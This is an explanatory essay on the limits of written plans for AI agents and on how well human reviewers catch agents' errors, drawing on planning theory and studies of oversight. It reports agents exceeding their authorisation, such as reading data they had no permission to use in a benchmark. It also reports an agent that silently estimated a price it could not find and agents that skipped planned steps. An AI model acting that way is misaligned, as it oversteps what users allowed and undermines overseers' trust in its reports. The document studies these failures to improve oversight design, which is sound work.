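*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within limits on data, tools, scope and time. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email might also search a manager's mailbox for useful details. Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks was designed with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that breaks a limit. The most capable of the 13 models broke a limit in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by reading data they had no permission to use.

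These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers built a temptation into every task. The limits also came partly from professional norms rather than from an approved plan. But in 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run succeeded without breaking a limit, so the violations were usually avoidable.

Models stronger than any in these studies now exist, and they may well be better at following plans. Following plans better wouldn't necessarily keep them within their limits, though. Cao and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke more limits, partly because weaker ones did less of everything. Separating planning from execution reduced the violations, but agents then completed far fewer tasks within the limits.

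An agent that needs to depart from its plan can also stop and ask the user. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to schedule such pauses by weighing the time a person spends checking against the time it takes to redo work after a mistake. In a study with 48 people, pauses during the task reduced average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

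That schedule minimises time and assumes that someone can redo the work, which isn't true of a permanent deletion. For the accounts, the software should pause whenever the agent is about to exceed what the administrator approved. The agent can remove accounts on the approved list without pausing, but it should ask before removing any others.

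## Why a finite written plan cannot fully specify behaviour

Even an agent that follows its plan closely can meet circumstances the plan doesn't cover. Suppose the administrator approves a corrected plan to delete accounts with no logins and no traffic for two years. Halfway through, the agent finds an account whose owner has died and whose family has asked for its contents. Under the plan, the agent should delete the account, but the administrator would almost certainly want the agent to stop.

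A longer plan could include a rule for this case, but other cases would remain. The argument for this is short:

1. There is no limit to the circumstances that could change what the executor ought to do.
2. The author of a plan can consider only some of them.
3. The executor may therefore meet a circumstance that the author never considered.
4. It must then either apply the plan's words anyway, which may be a mistake, or use judgement that the plan doesn't contain.

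A finite plan can still leave the executor no choice. "Delete every account whose last login is before the cutoff" determines what happens to every account in any database, so a computer can follow it without judgement. But following it deletes the 310 active accounts. A finite plan can't guarantee the *right* action in every circumstance. How close it can come depends on which circumstances matter and whether a short rule can cover them.

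### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Researchers who tried to describe actions in formal logic met the difficulty of endless circumstances in three forms.

The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a logical description states only that deleting an account removes it. This doesn't rule out that deleting account 12 also removes account 7031. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that an author can add a statement for each property an action leaves unchanged, but that M actions and N properties require almost M × N statements. A system with 40 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 8,000.

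Researchers instead wanted a default that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. This was hard to express in classical logic, where a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion, so a default can't have exceptions discovered later. Other kinds of logic allow such exceptions, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". PDDL has such a default built in.

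Philosophers took up the wider problem of how anyone determines which facts are relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning, it matters that the surface under the cup is now clear. The purpose of the account deletion matters in the same way. The backups are a sensible precaution if the company wants to simplify its database, but they defeat the purpose if a privacy law requires it to erase former customers' data.

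The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't set a limit in advance on what might be relevant. Fast search doesn't remove this difficulty, because a database that can return an account's interface traffic almost instantly will do so only if somebody thinks to ask for it.

The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, which *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes as effects that an action's specification leaves out but that follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on one another. For example, a database may require every invoice to belong to an existing account. Deleting an account then affects its invoices even if the definition of `delete` doesn't mention them, so the default assumption that anything unmentioned stays the same is wrong. The rule doesn't determine the outcome, since the database could erase the invoices, attach them to another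 account, or refuse the deletion.

The qualification problem is that the list of an action's preconditions has no natural end. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of a further requirement. Similarly, deleting an account is appropriate only if nobody uses it, the backup is readable, no court has ordered the company to keep the records, and so on. Agre and Chapman add that there can be reasons to stop even when every precondition is met. For example, a person can put on trousers over shoes, but it usually isn't sensible.

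Readers of a written plan assume by default that deleting one account leaves the others alone, which handles much of the frame problem. But the same default hides indirect effects and missing preconditions, because readers also assume that the invoices are safe and that no court is involved.

### The counting argument

Even if only 30 yes-or-no conditions mattered, such as whether an account has recent traffic or an unpaid invoice, most of the possible rules for handling accounts would be too long to write down.

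1. Thirty conditions can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which makes 1,073,741,824 situations.
2. A rule assigns "delete" or "keep" to each situation. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1,073,741,824 possible rules.
3. A text of L bits can distinguish at most 2^L rules. If every rule is to have its own text, some texts need about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 million characters at eight bits each.
4. Hardly any rules are much easier to describe. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than that.

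This count covers all possible rules, including ones nobody would want. A rule that kept accounts in some situations and deleted them in others, with no pattern, would count as much as "keep every account with recent traffic". The argument matters for real plans only if most sensible rules also lack a pattern, which researchers debated in the late 1980s.

### The universal-plans debate

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed plans that don't assume a particular starting point or course of events. A universal plan specifies a goal and a suitable reaction to each situation the planner anticipates. If something unexpected happens, the robot looks up the reaction for its new situation and continues from there.

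Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as a function from every possible situation to an action the agent can carry out immediately, and calls universal planning an "(almost) universally bad idea". The plan may not include "think about it and decide" as an action, because that would bring back ordinary planning.

Ginsberg then asked how large a circuit would have to be to store such a plan. Suppose that a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* possible actions, and that the circuit has *g* gates. Each gate has two inputs and one of 16 types. Each input, and each wire that triggers an action, can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. This allows at most

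16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits, compared with (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. For the circuits to be as numerous as the plans, the number of gates has to grow roughly as fast as 2^n. With 30 sensors and one action, it comes to about 20 million. Approximate actions don't help much, because a circuit that decides only whether to act faces the same exponential growth.

Ginsberg also gave the example of someone trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving them. After a while, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. The sensible response depends on many details, including whose baby it is.

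In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the same counting would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because real images have structure. Chapman expected everyday activity to have structure too, and wrote a program called Blockhead to show how structure can help.

Ginsberg had suggested that stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake" would be difficult for a universal plan, because there are more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Blockhead copies any stack it can see. It uses a few markers that point to places in the image, and repeats these steps:

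1. Find the next block to copy in the model stack, starting at the bottom.
2. Find another block with the same letter.
3. Move anything on top of that block to the table.
4. Put the block on the new stack, and move up one place in the model.

Blockhead doesn't need to identify the blocks it clears away, so it can treat many arrangements alike. Chapman's demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and the program acts correctly in all of them using a decision circuit of 152 gates.

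The circuit is small partly because the visual system does much of the processing. Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson that relied on specially designed sensors, including one that detected how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman's visual operations are more general, although the program read the positions of the blocks directly rather than extracting them from an image. A written plan can likewise be short because it leaves the difficult part to whoever carries it out. "Delete the accounts that ought to be deleted" is correct in every situation because it leaves the reader to work out which accounts those are.

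*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a way to use more memory in exchange for faster responses. These plans store reactions to classes of situations, so they don't need a separate entry for each situation. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later pointed out that Ginsberg's estimate treats the sensors as independent, even though a block on the table can't also be on another block. A world with N blocks has about N^N states, but the universal plans that Schoppers examined grew only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 would make such a plan about eight times as long, while the number of states would rise from 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁶.

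Schoppers attributed the saving to variables, which let one rule apply to whichever block is in a given position. The deletion script uses a variable for the account in the same way. If each of the 50,000 accounts is either used or unused, there are 2^50,000 possible combinations, and a single loop handles them all.

Structure doesn't make every problem easy, however. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, considered planning problems in general and asked for a universal plan that is reasonably small, responds quickly, and always reaches the goal if the goal is reachable. They proved that no such plan exists for every problem, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Without one of the first two requirements, the task becomes easy:

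- A huge decision tree can store the best action for every state and find it quickly.
- A small program can work out the shortest plan from the current state, take its first step, and start again. This may be very slow.

The small program is a planner, so a reviewer could read all of it, along with the goal, and still not know what it would do on a given day.

Ginsberg never denied that people can plan for likely events. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) found some agreement on the difference between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store answers for only some. Reviewers almost always deal with the second kind.

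The deletion plan was wrong because the agent left out a condition, not because of the plan's length. A correct rule for the 310 customers needs only one more condition, that the account has had no interface traffic. The counting argument takes the list of conditions as fixed, so it doesn't cover this kind of mistake, which can occur even in a plan short enough to read.

### Plans as resources for action

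Suchman argued that people use plans as resources when they act, and that plans don't determine what they do. In Suchman's example, a canoeist studies a set of rapids and plans a route between the rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill and responds to the current. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use those skills. Agre's *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988) similarly describes a plan as "merely one resource among many".

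Agre and Chapman used this idea to explain how a short plan can work. If the executor treats the plan as communication and not as a program, the planner doesn't have to spell everything out. Agre gave three people directions to a subway station about three blocks away:

- They left out a detour around a fence and the need to cross a second street.
- They named Essex Street, which had no sign near the junction.
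- They included a turn "up the hill", which was clear only because a person standing there could see just one hill.

All three people found the station. They already knew how to cross roads and how to tell a street from the entrance to a car park, which the directions didn't explain. Agre and Chapman suggest that every plan depends on shared understandings of this kind, and that nobody could list them all. Three successful walks aren't enough to prove such a general claim, but it is easy to find more omissions in the directions.

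A plan can be short because its executor will sensibly fill in what it omits, so a reviewer has to judge the executor as well as the plan. An instruction that is safe when carried out by an engineer who knows the company's customers could be dangerous when carried out by an agent that has only the database to work from.

Sensible executors also interpret prohibitions. Agre and Chapman recorded people playing video games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other might first turn right to shoot a monster, and neither thought the instruction had been disobeyed. In another game, a player said not to go below a certain line. Later they all crossed it, though nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they understood that the situation had changed. This is good teamwork in a game, but an agent told "don't touch the backups" might similarly decide that the instruction no longer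 applied once the deletion was finished.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the symbolic view of planning in 1993. They argued that programs such as Pengi, which Agre and Chapman wrote to play a game, do use symbols. For example, Pengi keeps track of "the bee I am chasing", which stands for something in the game even though it refers to different bees at different times. They also held that a symbolic system can respond to its surroundings and revise its plans as it acts.

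That dispute was mainly about how minds and programs work inside, and a reviewer doesn't need to settle it. Whether an executor revises a symbolic plan or improvises, it uses information that wasn't available when the plan was written.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. Two companies signing a ten-year contract can't foresee everything that might happen, and they may be unable to describe some events in terms that a court could check. In Oliver Hart and John Moore's theory, when the contract doesn't cover a situation, the right to decide belongs to whoever owns the asset involved, such as a factory or a machine.

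The executor of an agent's plan often has this right simply because it has access to the database. The plan's author can change that by adding one sentence: "Ask the administrator about anything this plan doesn't cover." That sentence applies to an unlimited number of situations, including the request from the family that wants a dead relative's records. But it works only if the executor recognises that a situation is outside the plan. The agent that selected the 310 customers saw only old login dates, which the plan did cover.

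Contracts also work because people fill the gaps with shared norms. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this point to AI. An employee hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because the employee knows that breaking it would be wrong and that others would object. An AI system that pursues only its stated objective has no such reason to avoid the vase, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems also need a way to learn and apply these norms.

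Norms would help with some of the gaps in the deletion plan. An agent that found an unexpected court order could work out that it should stop. But a norm against cutting off paying customers doesn't help an agent that doesn't know about the customers.

### Limiting behaviour instead of listing it

A finite text can't list the right action for every circumstance, but it can rule out an unlimited number of wrong ones. For example, the one-sentence rule "No table except `accounts` may change" applies to every sequence of commands that an executor might run, so the author doesn't need to predict them.

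Such a limit is most useful if software can enforce it. The database can reject any change outside the limit, whether it comes from the agent's own command or from a rule that erases invoices when their account is deleted. Nobody has to foresee this kind of ramification for the limit to prevent it. An enforced limit also stays in force even if an executor thinks the situation has changed.

Limits vary in how much judgement they require:

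| Limit | How software can enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No table except `accounts` may change | Block changes to other tables | Which accounts the agent deletes; effects outside the database |
| Delete at most 4,120 accounts | Count the deletions and stop at the limit | Which accounts the agent deletes |
| Delete no account with traffic in the past two years | Check the traffic records before each deletion | Use that the records miss |
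| Do no harm to customers | No direct method | What counts as harm, and who decides |

The agent could delete all 310 active accounts without breaking either of the first two limits. The traffic limit would protect them, but whoever wrote that limit would have to know that traffic mattered. Broad limits are therefore better at containing an unforeseen mistake than at preventing it.

The limit on harm covers far more cases than the others, but only because whoever interprets it must decide what counts as harm. Closing a neglected account might harm a customer who wanted to return, while keeping it might harm the same customer if thieves steal the data. Words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "unused" require the same kind of judgement. An author can replace "harm" with things that software can measure, such as refused requests and lost invoices, but that list will be incomplete too. It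 may be better to keep the word as guidance for the executor and add enforceable limits on the worst outcomes, such as a ban on permanent erasure.

Limits can also be wrong. If the law required the company to record each closure in another table, the table limit would block a proper deletion. This mistake is usually easier to notice than a missing precaution, because the executor stops and someone asks why.

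### Closure gaps in delegation to agents

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, apply similar ideas to companies that delegate work to AI agents. They use the term "closure gap" for something that remains unsettled when an agent has to act, and distinguish four kinds. In the account deletion, these would be:

| Closure gap | Unsettled question |
|---|---|
| Semantic | Does "unused" mean no logins or no use of any kind? |
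| Evidentiary | Is an old login date good enough evidence? |
| Procedural | Must the agent make a backup and delete in batches? |
| Institutional | May the agent erase customer records without further approval? |

They measure each gap as the probability that the matter is not yet specified well enough for the action. Their main hypothesis is that closing large gaps helps more than giving the model extra time to think. An agent could reason about login dates for hours without finding out what the administrator meant by "unused". They propose experiments to test this but report no results. Both are executives at a company that develops software for delegating work to agents.

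Armesto and Kolb also define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is in the envelope only if it meets the requirements for meaning, evidence, procedure and authority. An agent rebooking a business trip might be allowed to hold a seat on a domestic flight below a price limit, but not to buy the ticket. The agent asks when an action is at the edge of the envelope, and refers the decision to someone else or does nothing when the action is outside it.

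Approving each action separately isn't enough, so the envelope also needs rules about sequences and running totals. A company may allow an employee to prepare payments and to approve them, but forbid the same person from doing both for one payment. Similarly, deleting one account might be routine even where deleting 4,120 in an afternoon is not.

Some requirements, such as a price limit, are exact. Software has to infer others from ordinary language or uncertain evidence, and for these Armesto and Kolb make the envelope probabilistic. The agent may act only if the probability that all the requirements hold is above a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions. They also suggest rewording the requirements to see whether the set of permitted actions changes. A company could use this test to find out whether a word such as "harm" places a stable limit on its agent.

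Suppose the company requires the agent to be 90% confident that an account is unused before deactivating it, and 99.9% confident before erasing it. Of the 4,120 selected accounts, 3,810 (about 92.5%) are unused. An agent that knew this percentage but not which accounts were active would be allowed to deactivate the selected accounts but not erase them. But an agent that has checked only the login dates may be 99.9% confident and erase all 4,120.

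## How the presentation of a plan affects what reviewers notice

An administrator may approve a deletion plan without noticing that 310 of the accounts are active, even if the plan names the login column, lists its assumptions and comes with a preview. To measure how often reviewers miss errors, researchers have to give people plans or finished work containing errors they already know about.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

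A reviewer's hit rate is the share of flawed plans they reject, and the flawed plans they approve are misses. Their false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans they reject. A reviewer can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting every plan, so a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90%). Then:

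d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a reviewer can tell flawed plans from sound ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion, c, is positive for a reviewer who leans towards approving and negative for one who leans towards rejecting. Suppose three reviewers each judge 100 plans, of which 20 are flawed:

| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Approval rate | d′ | c |
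|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 76% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Guessing | 5 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 76% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious | 19 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 25% | 1.12 | −1.08 |

The first two have the same approval rate, but one catches more than three times as many flawed plans as the other. The third catches the most but also sends back 56 sound plans. A company might accept that for permanent deletions, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but not for routine edits.

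Most studies include only a few flawed items, which makes hit rates unstable. A reviewer who catches two out of two flawed items has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, which gives 2.5 / 3, or 83%.

Reviewers also miss errors for different reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to a person from whether the person can notice them. A clearer layout can help only if the cue is present. If neither the plan nor the preview mentions interface traffic, even an attentive administrator will miss the error.

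### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and an agent that wrote a plan for each. The agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

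Among people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted them, whether the plans were flawed or sound, so their distrust didn't help identify the flawed ones.

This is a little harsh on the participants, because He and colleagues counted any plan that scored below the maximum as flawed, and the agent often completed two of the three tasks with flawed plans anyway. The third task involved two currency transactions, and its plan put both in a single step, although the executor could carry out only one action per step. Without editing, this plan failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

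Of the people who could edit the flawed currency plan, 10% to 13% got the correct result, compared with none of those who could not. But editing made sound plans worse. The plan for setting an alarm started with a score of 5 out of 5, and editing lowered its average to between 4.3 and 4.8. When people did not supervise the individual actions, editing also lowered correct results on that task from 95% to 75%.

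Editing didn't improve people's judgement of the plans either. Trust counted as "calibrated" if a participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups. Half the plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%.

Explanations seem to help more, at least if they are correct. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, a standard PDDL problem. Each participant judged two plans in each of four conditions.

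| Source of the plans | Share that were correct | Average number judged correctly (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional planner | 100% | 1.76 |
| Language model | 50% | 1.52 |
| Language model, with an explanation | 50% | 1.76 |
| Language model, with a revision | 50% | 1.38 |

The improvement from 1.52 to 1.76 was statistically significant. But the explanation told participants whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it, for example that the robot had failed to move one of the balls. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a correct verdict, but not that they can find errors themselves. Participants who were given the explanation still misjudged about 12% of the plans.

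The traditional planner got the same score for a different reason. All of its plans were correct, so every mistake people made about them was a false alarm. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from other mistakes.

In the revision condition, participants chose a step, and the language model rewrote the rest of the plan from there. Participants judged the revised plans less accurately than the originals and trusted the planner more (4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85), although neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revisions had corrected the plans.

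### Plans that people prefer

People can also like working with plans without producing better results. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a plan mode for an agent in Microsoft Excel. The agent asked questions, wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, and waited for the user to start it. Twenty-four people each did one task with this mode and one without it. The tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations.

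Participants preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. With it, they spent fewer turns refining the result (1.4 instead of 2.2), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). The finished workbooks had similar features either way, and participants were about equally satisfied with them.

The agent's questions seem to have mattered more than the review of the plan. Participants answered 88 of 99 questions, and those answers contained 44% of the requirements they gave in plan mode. Only 10 of the 24 participants asked for changes to the first plan. Fourteen praised the option to edit or rearrange its steps, but only two used it. Kumar and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so we can't tell whether the participants who asked for no changes had overlooked something or had nothing to object to.

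In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), Balepur and colleagues tested more directly whether people can recognise a useful plan. Participants chose the plan they thought would best help them answer a question, then received one at random. They did about equally well whether or not they received the plan they had chosen. Superficial features influenced their choices, which is one more reason to expect that training on people's preferences will reward persuasive wording.

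### Errors in finished work

Researchers have tested error detection more thoroughly in finished work than in plans. Reviewing a record of completed actions differs from reviewing a plan because the reviewer can compare the record with the result. But designers of both records and plans have to choose between a long list of steps and a summary that may hide an error.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and summaries of them. In the first study, 12 people used the agent for several tasks, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the price of a youth ticket because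 it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the users noticed.

In the second study, 12 people judged the agent's answers with the help of three different summaries. The full record was also available.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Short text with links to evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
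| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

Each summary came with different questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference, and with so few judgements, chance may too. The participants' reasons are still informative, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the account deletion would also show a reasonable process, in which the agent selects accounts, backs them up, deletes them and reports the total.

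For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve other people each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below were calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
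| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people work faster and removed two false alarms, but they caught no more errors and were more confident about the ones they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent recorded it as met. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays.

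A plan with labelled assumptions could have the same effect. An administrator who sees a tick beside "Nobody uses these accounts" may be more confident that this is true than one whose plan doesn't mention it, even though both plans rely on the same login dates.

### Checks that can't reveal the error

Reviewers often miss errors even after doing some checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't detect.

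Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed a fix as when they made one. Time was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for the others.

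The researchers also traced how far each review got:

| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such targeted checks. The largest loss is between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

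The deletion plan encourages the same kind of uninformative check. An administrator might open ten of the selected accounts, confirm that every login date is more than two years old, and feel reassured. This check can't reveal the mistake, however many accounts the administrator opens. Checking the interface traffic for the same ten accounts would have about a 54% chance of finding an active customer, and checking it for 40 accounts would have about a 96% chance.

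Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Those 11 cases involved just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission so often that many people stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which published it to support a change to its own product, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 97% were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

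A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it didn't run the command.)

| Who caught the dangerous command | Number | Share |
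|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both | 137 | 13.0% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's screening model didn't get worse. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so adding their review to auto mode would have made very little difference.

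The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. People who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so d′ is unknown. If they rejected them as often as ordinary users reject prompts (3%), d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5, meaning they had some ability to recognise a dangerous command but were strongly inclined to approve. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups.

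Users describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't always notice or admit this.

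Most also said they pay more attention to riskier requests. More than three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 69.2% said they are less likely to approve deleting files. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

### Why a 39% rejection rate doesn't measure detection

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, since plans appear less often than permission prompts and cover a whole task. But the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch errors in plans.

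A user may reject a plan because they changed their mind, thought of another feature, disliked the approach or wanted a shorter document. In the WAYPOINT experiment, developers using ordinary plan mode asked for changes to a plan's presentation more often than they asked for tests or evidence. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to continue the discussion, so one task can produce several rejections before the user approves a plan.

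The rate of 39% is compatible with any level of detection. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious error and users reject 39:

| Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 100% | 24% |
| 8 of 20 | 31 of 80 | 40% | 39% |
| 0 of 20 | 39 of 80 | 0% | 49% |

To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish independently which plans were flawed. Anthropic doesn't report this, or why users rejected plans. In the deletion example, an administrator might reject the first plan because the final report lacks a chart, then approve a new version that includes one. The rejection would count towards the 39%, but the 310 customers would still lose their accounts.

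High approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Atlassian, which makes project management software, deployed a coding agent called HULA that writes a plan for an engineer to edit or approve before it writes any code. In an early trial, engineers approved about 82% of the plans. Only about a quarter of the tasks for which HULA then wrote code led to a proposed change to the software. The approved plans may still have been good, since code can be poor even when the plan is good, and people drop tasks for other reasons. HULA's approval rate may also have been higher than Claude Code's because its plans were better or its tasks simpler, rather than because its reviewers were less careful.

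### Treating the plan as the work

Having a plan to read can also make people pay less attention to the rest of an agent's work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 from the researchers' own company. Several treated a plan as an accurate account of the agent's work and judged the code partly by the quality of the plan. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and ignored the agent's intermediate steps.

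This saves a lot of reading, but it works only if the agent follows the plan. In the real coding sessions described earlier, agents often skipped planned steps. If an agent plans to check traffic before deleting accounts but skips the check, a developer who read the plan may be less likely to notice than one who had no plan and had to read the log.

The developers put considerable effort into their plans, often drafting them with the agent so that they would have less to correct later. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as practical ways to cope with more output than anyone can read. A similar shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a habit that lets silent defects go unnoticed. Some developers also trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, because they had no way to judge its work. The administrator who can't read SQL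 likewise has no way to judge the deletion script.

A company could keep reviews short by having software compare the log with the plan and show the reviewer only the steps that the agent skipped or added. The reviewer would no longer have to assume that the agent had followed the plan, but would still need to recognise which differences matter.

### Comparing formats

The direct evidence on which format helps people find errors is thin. The comparison of flowcharts, cited text and checklists is the closest, and it used finished work and a different set of questions for each format. The WAYPOINT experiment compared annotated plans with ordinary ones but planted no errors. None of the studies described here presented the same flawed plans in different formats before execution and counted how many errors people caught. They therefore leave several comparisons open:

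- prose against numbered or nested steps
- written steps against a diagram of the same steps
- a script against a prose description of it, for readers who can and can't program
- a plan alone against a plan with a computed preview

Guesses about what reviewers will notice, based on how each format works, could be wrong. A script shows exactly how the agent selects accounts, which should help an engineer, but its length might tire the reader before they reach that line. A diagram is quick to read but could make a faulty process look orderly.

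A fair experiment would pair each flawed plan with a sound version, show both in every format to different people, and record hits, false alarms and time. The errors should vary too, since a format that exposes a missing step may hide a wrong column. The experiment would also need to be much larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 95 independent judgements of flawed plans in each format, compared with 23 in the study of flowcharts and checklists.

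Companies can collect some of this evidence themselves. A company could occasionally send its administrators a planted plan that would delete active accounts, along with a sound plan of the same length, after making sure that neither can run. After a few months it would know how often its administrators catch this kind of mistake in the format they use, and how many good plans they reject. It should keep the planted plans rare and vary the errors, or administrators will learn to look for the test and overlook real mistakes.
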